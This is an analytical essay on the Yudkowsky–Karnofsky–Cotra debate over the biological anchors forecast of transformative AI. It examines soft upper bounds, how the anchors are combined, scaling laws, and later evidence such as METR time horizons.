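Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking the estimate is too late support Karnofsky's position more than they weaken it. Yudkowsky says that knowledge mostly accumulates and that developers look for the cheapest and quickest route. If AGI comes in 2025, some researchers may already know the route. If it comes in 2040, developers will have found one that Cotra could not have described. In both cases, he argues, her estimate was too high.

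Either outcome would make a point forecast wrong, but an upper bound would still hold, because AGI arrives early in both. Astral Codex Ten judged in 2026 that no new paradigm had yet appeared, but that this either-or reasoning for dates before 2050 had been "basically on the mark". The bound would fail if developers could afford the computation but still didn't know what to do with it. Yudkowsky has reasons to think this possible, but he never says how likely it is.

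He then offers OpenPhil an improved version of its approach. If people insist on using biology, he says, they should think of a range between two bad anchors. One is the computation evolution used to invent brains, which he remembers as about 10^43 operations, and the other is the computation of a single brain.

Yudkowsky imagines giving the researchers of 1960 a computer of practically unlimited power. The way to AGI that needed the least computation might then have been a giant evolutionary tournament among programs, using as much computation as evolution did. By 2020 researchers knew about gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. He thinks this cut the required computation by about ten orders of magnitude, bringing it closer to that of a single brain, and he expects future discoveries to cut it further.

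Yudkowsky calls this "a clever argument" for people who are making errors he can't fully correct, and warns that nobody can derive a date from it. Some researchers may already have unpublished ideas that put them much closer to the low end of the compute range. Still, the argument is similar to Karnofsky's. The evolutionary figure is the compute needed by someone who knows almost nothing, and more knowledge reduces it.

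Daniel Kokotajlo, who also forecasts AI, commented that Cotra's model already works this way, with the lifetime anchor at one end and the evolution anchor at the other. He thought she assumed algorithms would improve too slowly, which is an objection to the rate she chose rather than to her framework.

### How much of the essay concerns bounds

Karnofsky quotes Eliezer's first answer about soft upper bounds and says that, as far as he can tell, no other part of the essay addresses the idea. But other parts do. OpenPhil's charge of contradiction, which comes almost immediately afterwards, includes the phrase "soft upper bound" several times. The range between two anchors is also a bounding argument, though the essay doesn't call it one, and the 1988 scene contains two more examples.

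In one of them, Humbali claims that Moravec has at least shown that AGI is unlikely while the best supercomputers run at only 10^7 operations per second, and that it probably already exists once they reach 10^19. These limits are a million times lower and higher than Moravec's figure. Eliezer replies that such a wide range could easily contain the right answer by coincidence, and that he thinks the whole approach is misguided.

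Yudkowsky's footnote equates the upper limit with ten pods of TPU v4, a Google AI chip from 2021. So the limit was roughly within reach of a large company by then, but AGI didn't exist. This is the essay's most concrete evidence against an upper limit based on the speed of one brain. Cotra's anchors also count the compute needed for training, which Humbali's limit leaves out.

In the other example, the fictional Moravec argues that evolution is blind and stupid, so engineers with as much computation as evolution needed should soon work out how to use it. Eliezer answers that, if so, the supercomputers of 1988 should have come closer to matching the agility and eyesight of spiders. This objection is central because it disputes whether engineers can match biology with equal computation, but Yudkowsky gives it only one sentence and provides no figures for the spider or the supercomputers.

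Karnofsky missed several passages, but he was right that most of Yudkowsky's essay attacks a date. Yudkowsky's later post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* does too. In it, he describes the foundation's 2020 position as centred on the report's median and complains that beliefs of this kind controlled funding. Someone worried about where the money went had good reason to attack the median, since readers were likely to act on it whatever Karnofsky wrote about bounds.

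Karnofsky also suspected that the person behind the character Somebody on the Internet had meant evolution's computation as a soft upper bound. But the character concludes that AGI "isn't coming any time soon", which an upper bound on the computation required can't support.

### Twenty watts

Eliezer's strongest argument against Somebody on the Internet is an analogy with power consumption. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will also need about 20 watts, or that it will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power. Eliezer says that if it were valid to reason from the brain's computation, it should be equally valid to reason from its power consumption. Since the argument about power is absurd, he concludes that the general form of argument must be invalid.

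Yudkowsky agrees with the objection that computers use energy very differently from brains, and says they will use computation very differently too. He argues that people notice the problem with comparing energy use only because they know something about food, cells and electric current. Comparing computation looks reasonable to them because they don't know how the brain uses it or how the first AGI will. He thinks that if they learned the details of both, they would see equally enormous differences and abandon the comparison.

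Karnofsky replied that he would take an interest in a forecast based on power if the world met six conditions:

1. Researchers had a sensible way to count only the power that does useful computation, leaving out waste.
2. AI systems improved steadily as they used more of it.
3. Their power use had only just come within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's.
4. They were only now succeeding at tasks such as vision and speech recognition, which probably mattered in evolution and which programmers had not managed to describe as explicit rules.
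5. They had begun to show insect-like abilities at about the time they used an insect's amount of power.
6. No better measure had the same properties.

He thinks computation is the better measure because he would expect extra power to be used mainly for extra computation. He would still treat the forecast as one tool among several.

The list is a good answer to the charge that the argument proves too much. Yudkowsky's objection works if the amount of computation the brain uses is an arbitrary number, like its weight or temperature. Karnofsky singles out computation because AI systems have tended to improve as they used more of it, and to reach animal-like abilities at roughly the amounts animal brains use.

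Whether Karnofsky's condition about insects has been met is a factual question. The condition is close to the reverse of Yudkowsky's remark about spiders, but both could be true, since the remark concerns the machines of 1988 and the condition those of recent years. That would suggest that the match between computation and ability depends on having the right algorithms. Neither Karnofsky's reply nor Yudkowsky's essay offers measurements.

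The analogy is a stronger objection when applied to bounds, though neither of them applies it that way. The brain proves that 20 watts is enough for general intelligence, but 20 watts would have been a poor soft upper bound on the power of the first AGI, because a single data-centre chip now draws several hundred. The amount of a resource that nature needed is an upper bound for engineers only if they can use that resource about as well as nature does.

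Karnofsky says, without explaining why, that there is more reason to expect this of computation, which depends on software, than of power, which depends on hardware. His case is easier to make for the evolution anchor, because engineers then only have to do better than natural selection's search, not match the finished brain. He finds it hard to see how the total computation evolution used could be irrelevant, since people can probably use computation "at least as intelligently as evolution did".

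### Two paths to intelligence

Adam Shimi, who works on AI alignment, restated Yudkowsky's objection in a comment under Karnofsky's reply. Evolution and human researchers both search a space of possible designs, he wrote, but they take fundamentally different paths through it, so one path can't be used to predict the other until someone shows that they are connected. He thought Karnofsky had simply assumed that human research follows the same path or a faster one, which was the assumption Yudkowsky was attacking.

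Shimi accepted one kind of upper bound, the computation needed to simulate all of evolution up to the first humans, provided researchers knew the level of detail required. But nobody knows how much detail is needed, and he thought the number was so large that it had no bearing on timelines.

Karnofsky answered that the evolution anchor is a minor part of Cotra's method and serves mainly as an upper bound. He also argued that the number is not too large to matter, since the anchor alone still gives about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century. He did not think that showing A and B are very different defeats the guess that B will need no more computation than A did. He conceded that the comparison is loose, involves a lot of guesswork, and fails for anyone who doesn't share certain premises and intuitions.

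Yudkowsky is right that knowing engineers use a different method from biology isn't enough to tell whether they will need more or fewer resources. Engineers do arithmetic with far less machinery than a brain needs, but they use far more power than a brain to run an AI system.

Another commenter challenged the claim that AI research and evolution follow unrelated paths, because researchers know about brains and partly copy them, as DeepMind has done. This makes it more plausible that researchers will reach the same kind of result, though copying the brain's design would not by itself show how much computation training requires.

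Yudkowsky and Shimi still need to show that the differences between biology and AI development are likely to increase the compute required. Nearly everything they say about those differences suggests a decrease. Evolution had no foresight and people have insight, the brain is an inefficient computer, and developers look for methods that need less compute. They can reply that nobody may find a working method in time. That is a strong reason for doubt, but Yudkowsky doesn't assign it a probability.

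Karnofsky's argument has the same gap. People could use each unit of computation more intelligently than evolution did and still not have a working method by 2060 or 2100. Evolution's search already had bodies, predators and a whole planet, while researchers have to supply whatever their search needs. Karnofsky relies on money and time to close this gap.

A reader can use the numbers in Cotra's report to estimate how much doubt would make the bound useless. Cotra gives a 90% probability that the evolution anchor's computation is enough. If a reader lowers that to 50%, spreads the extra doubt evenly over all the anchors, and puts the chance that data and methods are ready at 80%, the lower bound on the probability of transformative AI by 2100 drops to about 36%.

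The probability falls to 20%, the figure from Open Philanthropy's semi-informative priors, only when the reader thinks there is less than a 30% chance that any method people could find would work with as much computation as evolution used. At that point the biological calculation adds nothing to a forecast that ignores biology. Yudkowsky's "probably false" is about scaling up GPT, and a reader could accept it and still be much less pessimistic about other methods.

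## Cotra's own reading and her responses to the critique

Cotra had considered much of Yudkowsky's complaint more than a year before he published it. In a section of her 2020 report, which Karnofsky quotes at length in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, she discusses what follows if transformative AI arrives by a path she did not model. She starts from the argument Karnofsky uses for his bound, but ends by treating her median as a real estimate of the date.

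### One route among many

Cotra estimates the probability that some project could afford to train a transformative model with contemporary methods if algorithms, prices and spending follow a "business-as-usual" course. She calls this the "big model path", and writes that she is not directly estimating the probability of transformative AI. In a May 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, she said she used affordability as a proxy for arrival because it was "something concrete that we can get a median for".

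She considers two alternatives to that path. Many technologies, none of them transformative alone, could together speed up the economy, or someone could build a single transformative program with methods not derived from modern machine learning. She expects people to take whichever route opens first. So if the big model path is possible, and her estimates of its affordability are right for every year, her probabilities "should be underestimates" and her dates should be too late.

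The first condition matters most. Cotra thinks the path is possible because local search is feasible in theory. Local search improves a design through many small changes, as natural selection and neural network training do. Readers who doubt that such a search would succeed with the computation she allows, as Yudkowsky does for 2021 techniques, have no reason to call her probabilities underestimates.

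She also interprets the anchors more loosely than the formulas suggest. She assumes that each one covers a fairly broad space of unknown methods of about the same technical difficulty, and describes one method as an illustration. This weakens Yudkowsky's objection that the first AGI may lack the properties her formula takes as inputs, but it also removes some of the support for the numbers. If the medium-horizon anchor stands for any method of roughly that difficulty, the horizon and the parameter count no longer explain why the difficulty is 3 × 10^34 FLOP and not a thousand times less, and the figure depends on Cotra's sense of how hard the problem is.

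### How she reaches a central estimate

Cotra argues that her probabilities are too low, but then writes that other distortions in the analysis push them up. After allowing for those, she finds it "fairly unclear" whether the probabilities are too low. Some of her technical advisers remained fairly confident that they were. These advisers gave more weight to the anchors that require less computation and had more faith in the argument about routes that require less computation.

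Cotra decided that the most reasonable reading was "a rough central estimate", neither especially conservative nor especially aggressive. She admitted that she had reached it by mentally combining many considerations that a fully principled analysis would handle separately.

In the interview, Cotra said transformative AI could come sooner if people combined specialised models with ordinary hand-written programs, and later if a project could pay for the computation but lacked the data or training environments. Filan raised the possibility that a project could afford an enormous training run but have to wait decades for it to finish. Cotra thought developers could do most of the work in parallel for the lower and middle anchors. She was less sure about the highest ones, and accepted that this might shift some of the probability towards later dates.

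Karnofsky reads Cotra as believing that her median is structurally likely to be too late, and as adjusting in the other direction partly because of the burden of proof. He says he adjusts more than she does.

### The model in 2025 and in 2075

Cotra did not expect these errors to cancel at every date. She expected her model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the very short term, such as by 2025, because a few years is too little time to build datasets, test systems for robustness and satisfy regulators, even for a project that can afford the computation. She expected it to understate the chance by a date such as 2075, because people would probably have found an entirely different path by then.

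The possible correction is much larger for 2075 than for the mid-2020s. Cotra told Filan that her model gave about a 3% chance within five years, so it could overstate the mid-2020s probability by at most about three percentage points. The model's probability for 2075 lies between its 50% for 2052 and its almost 80% for 2100, which leaves at least 20 points for an upward correction.

If Cotra's probability curve is too high in 2025 and too low in 2075, a corrected curve must cross it in between. Her median of 2052 is right only if the curves cross close to that year. If they cross in 2035, her model gives too low a probability of transformative AI by 2052, so the corrected median is earlier than hers.

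Her two reasons, taken alone, suggest an early crossing. The shortage of time to build datasets and infrastructure should matter less with each decade, and the chance that somebody has found another path keeps growing. To keep the median near 2050, Cotra needs a correction that doesn't shrink over time, such as lasting doubt about whether the method works or a heavy burden of proof. She mentions such considerations but doesn't estimate their size.

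Cotra's forecasts only partly fit her argument. In an interview around the start of 2021, she gave a 12% to 15% chance by 2036, a median of 2055 and a 70% to 80% chance this century. Her 2036 figure is below the model's 18%, consistent with what she wrote about near dates. But her figure for the century is no higher than the model's, even though she had argued that the model understates the later decades.

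She also told Filan that her distribution was "somewhat wider" than the model's, because the model could be wrong. Lowering the probability of arrival by early dates and raising it by later ones makes a distribution narrower. Doubt about the model could explain her wider distribution, but it works against the correction she proposed for 2075.

### Can the median also be a bound?

Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo both thought that Cotra's median was predictably too late. Yudkowsky makes the general point in the scene with Somebody on the Internet. OpenPhil says that people could tell only in hindsight that Somebody's evolutionary figure was too high, since nobody in 2006 knew that gradient descent would be the method of choice. Eliezer replies that he hadn't foreseen gradient descent either. He had dismissed the figure because it assumed a method for people with no idea how to design a mind, and such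 a method was bound to need an insane amount of compute.

A forecaster can know that an estimate is too high without knowing which more efficient method will show this, and anyone who expects to lower an estimate later should lower it now.

In a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, Kokotajlo wrote that the long-horizon anchor is a soft upper bound and that he thought the medium-horizon anchor was one too. Cotra had averaged them in as if each were a central guess, which in his view skewed her distribution toward later dates.

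A rough calculation with Cotra's weights shows how much this matters. It treats each anchor as a single number, its median. Cotra puts 35% on 3 × 10^33 FLOP or less and 65% on 3 × 10^34 or less, so her median requirement is 3 × 10^34. If the long-horizon and evolution anchors are only upper bounds, their 25 points can be spread over the four lower anchors in proportion to those anchors' weights. The median then stays at 3 × 10^34, but about 48% lies at or below 3 × 10^33, just under the 50% that would lower the median to that figure.

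If the medium-horizon anchor is also only an upper bound, and its weight goes to the remaining three anchors in the same way, the median falls by a factor of 3,000 to 10^31 FLOP. With prices and requirements each halving every 2.5 years and spending doubling every two, a project could afford that much computation about nine years earlier. The dispute over the median therefore depends mainly on the medium-horizon anchor.

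David Roodman, an economist who reviewed the draft in April 2020, also questioned how Cotra combines the anchors. His main criticism, according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* (2022), was of the draft's "ecumenical" approach, which mixes rival hypotheses by weight and so keeps their full spread. A forecaster could instead treat the anchors as separate evidence about one number. If two anchors have equally wide normal distributions centred on 10^30 and 10^36 FLOP, this method gives an estimate centred on 10^33 and narrower than either.

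Neither procedure suits an anchor that is only an upper bound. Such an anchor should remove most of the probability above it without determining how the rest is distributed.

In a review under Cotra's 2020 post, Kokotajlo called her report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines. He compared its framework to climate models, while Karnofsky later contrasted the two. Kokotajlo thought the framework could accommodate most objections. For example, someone who believes that data is the real obstacle can raise the estimate of the computation needed in 2020, then lower it at whatever rate they expect data collection to improve. Cotra wrote in the post that she had focused on the structure and that the quantities were "very much in flux".

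### When the errors cancel

Cotra responds to the charge that her estimate is predictably too late by saying that she has corrected both for routes that would need less compute and for errors that make the estimate too early, and that these corrections roughly balance. Her position is consistent, because an uncorrected calculation that serves as a soft upper bound can give the same date as a corrected central estimate if the corrections add up to about zero.

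Whether they add up to zero depends on what the delays affect. Suppose a project can afford the big run in 2050, and someone finds a cheaper route whose computation is affordable in 2040. Suppose too that collecting the right data takes some extra years. These numbers are invented for illustration:

| Situation | Big run ready | Cheaper route ready | AI arrives | 2050 as a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
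| A ten-year data delay affects both routes | 2060 | 2050 | 2050 | Correct |
| A ten-year data delay affects only the big run | 2060 | 2040 | 2040 | Ten years too late |
| A three-year data delay affects both routes | 2053 | 2043 | 2043 | Seven years too late |
| A ten-year data delay, and nobody finds a cheaper route | 2060 | None | 2060 | Ten years too early |

The errors cancel only when the delay also affects the cheaper route and is about as long as that route's head start. If the delay affects only the big run, the errors don't cancel, because developers will already have succeeded by the cheaper route. A shortage of suitable training tasks would probably delay most methods that learn by trial and error. It would have much less effect on a route built from specialised systems and hand-written programs, one of Cotra's own examples of how transformative AI might come early.

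If the four situations are equally likely, the chance of arrival is 50% by 2043 and 75% by 2050, so 2050 is a reasonable soft upper bound but later than the median. If the last situation has a probability of 45% and the others share the rest equally, the chance by 2050 falls to 55%. Cotra's 2050 then works as a central estimate, because it is close to the median, but it is barely an upper bound.

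The burden of proof does not fit the table because it reflects doubt about the forecaster's reasoning, not a real-world delay. It can lower the probability of arrival by 2050 even if no data shortage ever occurs. Cotra can legitimately include it, but it doesn't indicate how long developers will need, and a reader who trusts the reasoning more than she does will have an earlier median.

### How large the errors could be

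Filan asked Cotra whether the error from things outside her model was larger or smaller than the uncertainty inside it. She thought it was smaller, because her estimate of the computation needed to train a transformative model spans about 22 orders of magnitude and she didn't think the omitted considerations amounted to that much.

At the rates used above, a ten-year error corresponds to about four orders of magnitude, which is small compared with 22. But if the omitted factors consistently make the estimate ten years too late, the median will be ten years too late however wide the distribution is.

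The 22 orders of magnitude also describe only the compute requirement, not how fast prices and algorithms improve. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, made this criticism in a review that Astral Codex Ten quotes, arguing that the model was overconfident because Cotra had entered core variables such as the halving time of compute prices as single values.

Cotra trusted the median more than any other output. When she gave all six anchors equal weight, or kept only the three neural-network anchors, the median and the probability of transformative AI within 30 years hardly changed. Astral Codex Ten likewise reported in 2026 that keeping only the anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely alters the estimates. These checks show that the median depends little on how the anchors are weighted, but they would not detect an error that moves every anchor's date in the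 same direction.

Equal weights did change the probabilities for the next five and ten years considerably. This early part of the distribution was not the output Cotra trusted most, but she said that Open Philanthropy cared most about it. The foundation's biggest decision was whether there was a good case for a chance of transformative AI in the "tens of percent" within 10 to 20 years.

*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* collects the most conservative and most aggressive estimates from her report:

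| Cotra's estimate | Chance by 2036 | Chance by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 2% | 60% | 2090 |
| Best guess | 18% | 80% | 2050 |
| Aggressive | 45% | 90% | 2040 |

*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* shows that Cotra's inputs could move the median forty years later but only ten years earlier. In 2020 she evidently saw more room for a later date than for an earlier one.

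### Objections she answered before the essay

In May 2021, half a year before Yudkowsky's essay, Cotra discussed several of its themes with Filan. She described the biological forecasts of the 1990s, which she associated with Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil. These forecasts placed AGI between 2010 and 2030, based on when a computer as powerful as the brain would be cheap. She thought they left out the cost of finding the right program to run on it, and she considered the treatment of that cost her report's main contribution.

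In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the character OpenPhil makes a similar argument against Moravec. The character Eliezer replies that Moravec's omission of the compute needed to search for a program looks obvious only to someone who has never learned any AI technique except deep learning. This is a fair warning about hindsight, but it doesn't show that the search takes no compute. It also leaves open whether training a huge network is the right way to measure that compute.

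Cotra herself objected that her method is "timeless". She said the basic argument about the brain's computation was available in 1950, as was a rough theory of how much data a model needs. Someone who made the calculation then might have chosen the same central estimate of the computation required, even though algorithms would later improve by a factor of ten to a thousand.

She tried to deal with this by comparing recent human technology with its natural counterparts, such as cameras with eyes, to see how far engineers still lagged behind evolution. She also made her distribution for the model's size wide enough that ten years of algorithmic progress either way would not change the overall picture. The wide distribution protects the estimate against a modest error about how good the algorithms of 2020 were, but not against the case Yudkowsky had in mind, in which researchers lack a method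 that works at all.

Filan also raised a version of the false precision charge, suggesting that if looking directly at AI leaves the date very unclear, borrowing from biology may only make it seem clearer. Cotra replied that direct extrapolation requires a scale for how impressive AI is, and that people choose wildly different ones. Some reason that AI has automated 0.1% of jobs, so transformative AI is a thousand years away. Others reason that AI can already see, hear and use language, so combining these abilities will take only a few years. She said that computation gives forecasters something they can measure, and that her own uncertainty ranged from about 10 to 80 years, rather than from one to a thousand.

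Cotra's reply addresses the choice of scale, but Yudkowsky's joke about the IQ needed to destroy the world concerns the threshold on that scale. Her only support for a threshold is the anchors, which narrow the range if a reader already thinks the brain or evolution is informative about what engineers will need.

People with short timelines objected instead to Cotra's discount on the cheapest requirements. Although the discount shrank as the cost rose and vanished at $30 billion, they felt it ruled out their view in advance. She conceded that it "sort of" did, though not absolutely.

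She also said that an experiment could change her mind. Researchers would train a model on a puzzle game that takes good players an hour to solve and gives no feedback until the end. If the training took far less compute than an hour-long horizon implies, she would put a lot more weight on the short-horizon anchor. If it took more compute than expected, she would put less weight on that anchor.

### What she said after the essay

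Cotra seems never to have written a point-by-point rebuttal of Yudkowsky. *AI timelines by bio anchors* (Aldred, 2022), a collection of contributions to the debate, lists her draft report, five talks and interviews, and her two-year update. The direct reply to Yudkowsky in the collection is by Karnofsky.

In autumn 2021 she did join Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher she had consulted for the report, in written discussions of AI progress that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published. They argued mainly about whether AI would improve smoothly or in sudden jumps. This matters for her method because a forecaster can extrapolate a requirement that falls steadily but not one that drops suddenly when somebody has a new idea. The first discussion appeared days before Yudkowsky's essay, so that one was not a reply to it.

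Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, published in August 2022, moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. She kept the framework but changed its inputs. She lowered the bar for transformative AI to a system that could automate AI research. She thought training might not have to reproduce the slow process by which evolution shaped the ability to learn, which made short training horizons more plausible. She also treated a scaled-up GPT as a separate anchor and allowed for early AI products to increase spending and speed up research.

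One correction pushed the forecast later. In 2022 DeepMind found that training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so the exponent of 0.8 in Cotra's training formula should have been 1. Under DeepMind's rough rule of 20 pieces of data per parameter, a brain-scale model needs about ten times as much data as her formula implies. At the rates used earlier, this means that training such a model becomes affordable two or three years later.

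Most of these changes address Kokotajlo's critique better than Yudkowsky's. Cotra adjusted her own model and concluded that the requirement was probably lower than she had thought. She said the changes came largely from thinking and conversations, more than from events in the world. She still did not expect a sudden jump in generality from somebody stumbling on a deep core of intelligence, which was the idea closest to Yudkowsky's outlook.

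Karnofsky's reply cannot fully replace one from Cotra. He presents her intended reading as similar to his own, and the passages he quotes do contain the argument for a bound. But they also contain her decision to treat the result as a central estimate, and Yudkowsky's objection that her forecast is too late applies to that decision. Someone who accepts everything Karnofsky says about bounds can still think that Cotra's median was too late.

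Evidence up to 2026 does not show whether her errors offset each other. Astral Codex Ten attributes the late median mainly to her forecast of algorithmic progress, which she used to calculate affordability. That mistake would have made the date too late even if cheaper routes and missing data had balanced out as she supposed.

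## Whether enough compute would suffice

Prices and algorithmic progress matter only if some amount of computation would be enough to produce transformative AI. Karnofsky thinks some large amount probably would be, and Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows that. This disagreement comes before any question of what the computation will cost or when a project could pay for it.

### What Cotra claims

In a comment under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Cotra asks readers to imagine a team about as large as the one behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, with two to five years to complete a task. The team can buy unlimited computation, data and low-skilled labour at the prices of the year it starts, and its budget may exceed all the money in existence. The difficulty of the task in that year is the budget that the team's best plan would need, and the compute requirement is the amount of computation the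 team would buy under that plan. Cotra doesn't claim that a brain-sized version of GPT-3 would transform the world.

She admitted that the definition was convoluted, but after about ten hours of thought she had found nothing better. She wanted a requirement that falls over time but does not imply that anyone can turn computation into a solution overnight.

Ajeya Cotra claims that a team starting in 2020 would probably have built transformative AI if given an amount of computation somewhere between that of one human lifetime and that of evolution. The team may invent techniques as it goes, so the failure of one architecture would not refute her claim. That freedom also makes the claim hard to test, because nobody can give a real team 10^35 FLOP and see whether it succeeds.

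Cotra assigned a 10% probability to all the anchors being too low. Kokotajlo, in the comments under *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, describes this as the chance that no amount of computation would be enough with the ideas of 2020, not even 10^70 FLOP, which is 10^29 times evolution's computation. He could think of two reasons that much might not suffice. A brute search might never find some crucial design, or nobody might be able to supply the right data and training environments. He guessed that data and environments account for about half of the 10%, though he thought the line between the two reasons was blurry.

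Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's report, doubts that deep learning scales as far as the anchors require. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, she thinks progress may depend on a new paradigm, which could add well over thirty years to the forecast. She also thinks that rerunning evolution would require searching the range of brain designs that evolution explored and simulating an environment, and that the evolution anchor omits the compute for both.

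The same table lists Yudkowsky under "paradigm shift", but he expects new paradigms to make AI cheaper and bring it sooner, whereas Lin worries that transformative AI can't be built without one. Only her concern threatens an upper bound, because developers who need a new paradigm and don't find it will fail however much computation they use. If a new paradigm is helpful but not necessary, they can still succeed without it by brute force.

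Karnofsky thought it was wrong to be confident that a new paradigm would dominate by 2040. Deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and he suspected that AI researchers changed approach more often before 2012 because they were making less progress. This is a reasonable answer to Yudkowsky, but it strengthens Lin's worry, because if new paradigms are rare and transformative AI needs one, the wait could be long.

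### Two arguments that leave evolution out

The evolution anchor shows that a given amount of compute is enough only if people search for designs at least as well as natural selection did. Kokotajlo and two researchers at Epoch AI have tried to argue from AI itself rather than from biology.

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Kokotajlo imagines that researchers in 2020 had a trillion times more compute than their largest training runs used, or about 10^35 FLOP instead of 10^23. He describes projects they could have started with ideas they already had. These include OmegaStar, a much larger successor to AlphaStar; Skunkworks, which searches through engineering designs and tests them in detailed simulations; and a project that evolves artificial creatures.

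In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, Kokotajlo argued to Vanessa Kosoy that anyone who thinks 10^35 FLOP would not be enough has to believe that all the projects and every easy variation on them would fail. He asked her what the obstacles would be. He thought 10^35 FLOP would "probably be enough" and reported that Cotra put the chance at 50%.

Kokotajlo's claim has the form of a soft upper bound, since it gives an amount of compute that the true requirement probably doesn't exceed. The long list of projects would support the claim more if they would fail for different reasons, but several depend on a simulation that rewards the right behaviour and could all fail for lack of one.

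Kosoy's objection was more basic. She asked what a requirement in 2020 FLOP means if 2020 methods stop improving at some point. Someone can extend the curve of past progress to 10^35 FLOP, but the result may not describe any existing method.

*The Direct Approach* (2023), by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, starts instead from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs that relate a language model's loss to the computation used in training. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, or fragment of text. Some loss is unavoidable, because even a perfect predictor can't know exactly what a person will write next. The loss above that minimum measures how much the model's text differs from human text.

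Imagine an ideal judge who reads a passage and has to decide whether a person or the model wrote it. On average, each token of the model's text moves the judge's log odds by the amount of the excess loss, so

tokens needed ≈ ln(odds required) / excess loss per token

If the excess is 0.01 and the judge starts with no opinion, reaching odds of 9 to 1 takes about 220 tokens, a long paragraph. If the excess is 0.0001, it takes about 22,000 tokens, which is longer than most scientific papers. A model that writes whole papers the judge can't distinguish from a scientist's could presumably do the thinking that goes into them. The scaling law gives the computation needed to reduce the excess that far.

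Barnett and Besiroglu call the result an upper bound. A model could do excellent research in a style that is immediately recognizable as a machine's, so models should become competent before they can imitate humans perfectly. The bound is sensitive to the length of text they choose. Under the scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022, cutting the excess loss to a tenth takes roughly three million times as much computation.

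Their method also works only if the scaling law holds far beyond the training runs it was derived from and the training text contains the skill in question. Yudkowsky denied that the law would hold that far.

### The forecast that GPT would level off

In December 2021 Yudkowsky mostly suspected that if someone enlarged the exact GPT architecture to the size that Cotra's report treats as human, and trained it with the techniques of the day, its loss would flatten out not far beyond the level of GPT-3. He suspected it would behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better", though OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4 and he was guessing at what it would be like.

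A human-sized model in Cotra's report has about 3 × 10^14 parameters, roughly 1,700 times GPT-3's 175 billion. The evidence comes from smaller models, so it can count against the forecast but can't show conclusively whether it is right.

The evidence on loss does count against him. Astral Codex Ten judged in 2026 that the scaling laws had mostly held and that the improvement since 2020 had come from computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether the older design's gains from computation were running out. It compared a modern Transformer, the type of network behind GPT, with a "retro" version that lacked four of the main improvements made since 2017. As computation grew, the two versions' loss, minus the unavoidable part, fell at nearly the same rate. The improvements tested were worth less than a factor of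 ten in computation altogether, and the old design's loss showed no sign of flattening before the new one's. The models were tiny, though, with at most 29 million parameters.

A flat loss curve would also be weaker evidence against scaling than it seems. Every language model's loss eventually approaches an unavoidable floor, and a small reduction near it could still come with a large gain in ability.

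AI systems have clearly surpassed GPT-4. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a system can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That is more than 250 times as long, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

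However, Yudkowsky's forecast was about scaling up one recipe, and developers changed the recipe. They added much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score. They also let models use test-time compute, which is extra computation for working through a problem before answering. Astral Codex Ten dates a bend in the growth of time horizons to 2024 and the invention of test-time compute, and points out that Cotra wasn't measuring that quantity.

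METR tests finished systems, so its figures can't show how much of the gain came from each change. Loss kept falling as models grew, which Yudkowsky didn't expect. A scaled-up GPT with nothing added might still have been only modestly more useful than GPT-4.

If so, his forecast would be right without contradicting Cotra's claim, because her team is free to change the recipe. In July 2020 she had already described part of the new recipe, using the example of a company automating customer service. The company would train a model on internet text, fine-tune it on call transcripts, and improve it through reinforcement learning from people's ratings. For programming, the score could depend on whether the code ran without errors and passed its tests. She expected methods very close to those of 2020 to automate more than 5% of economically valuable work or make it much more efficient.

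Her sketch did not include test-time compute, but developers had it by 2024, within the two to five years she gives her imaginary team and with far less money. This is some evidence that a well-funded team finds ways around a limit in its first method. How much more progress is needed is uncertain, because METR's tasks last hours and a transformative system may have to manage projects that last months.

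Yudkowsky also named mixture-of-experts models as a change within deep learning that could upset Cotra's numbers. These models divide the work among smaller networks and use only some of them at a time. He didn't expect much of the technique, but said an improvement of that kind would make her calculation obsolete if it cut computing costs by more than half in two years. Gundlach and colleagues, relying on other researchers' work, put its gain at about a factor of two. They found much larger gains from a change of architecture, the subject of Yudkowsky's other test.

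### Whether old methods could match new ones

Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a task every two to three years. Yudkowsky ran this assumption backwards. If it were true, he said, somebody should be able to do two things:

- Train a model with no technique invented after 2017, and so no Transformer, to the level of GPT-2 with only about twice as much computation as GPT-2 used.
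- Play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computation and only the technology of 2006.

More generally, about fifty times the computation should let pre-deep-learning methods reproduce any achievement of 2021. He plainly thought this absurd.

Cotra replied in the comments that she thought good researchers could have matched GPT a couple of years earlier with somewhat more computation, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more, but she wasn't sure of the ratios. Her definition also gives the team a few years to improve the old technology, which Yudkowsky holds fixed. A team that started in 2006 with unlimited computation might have invented much of deep learning in that time. Kokotajlo guessed that she would also say the halving time is an average and that progress is much faster on some tasks.

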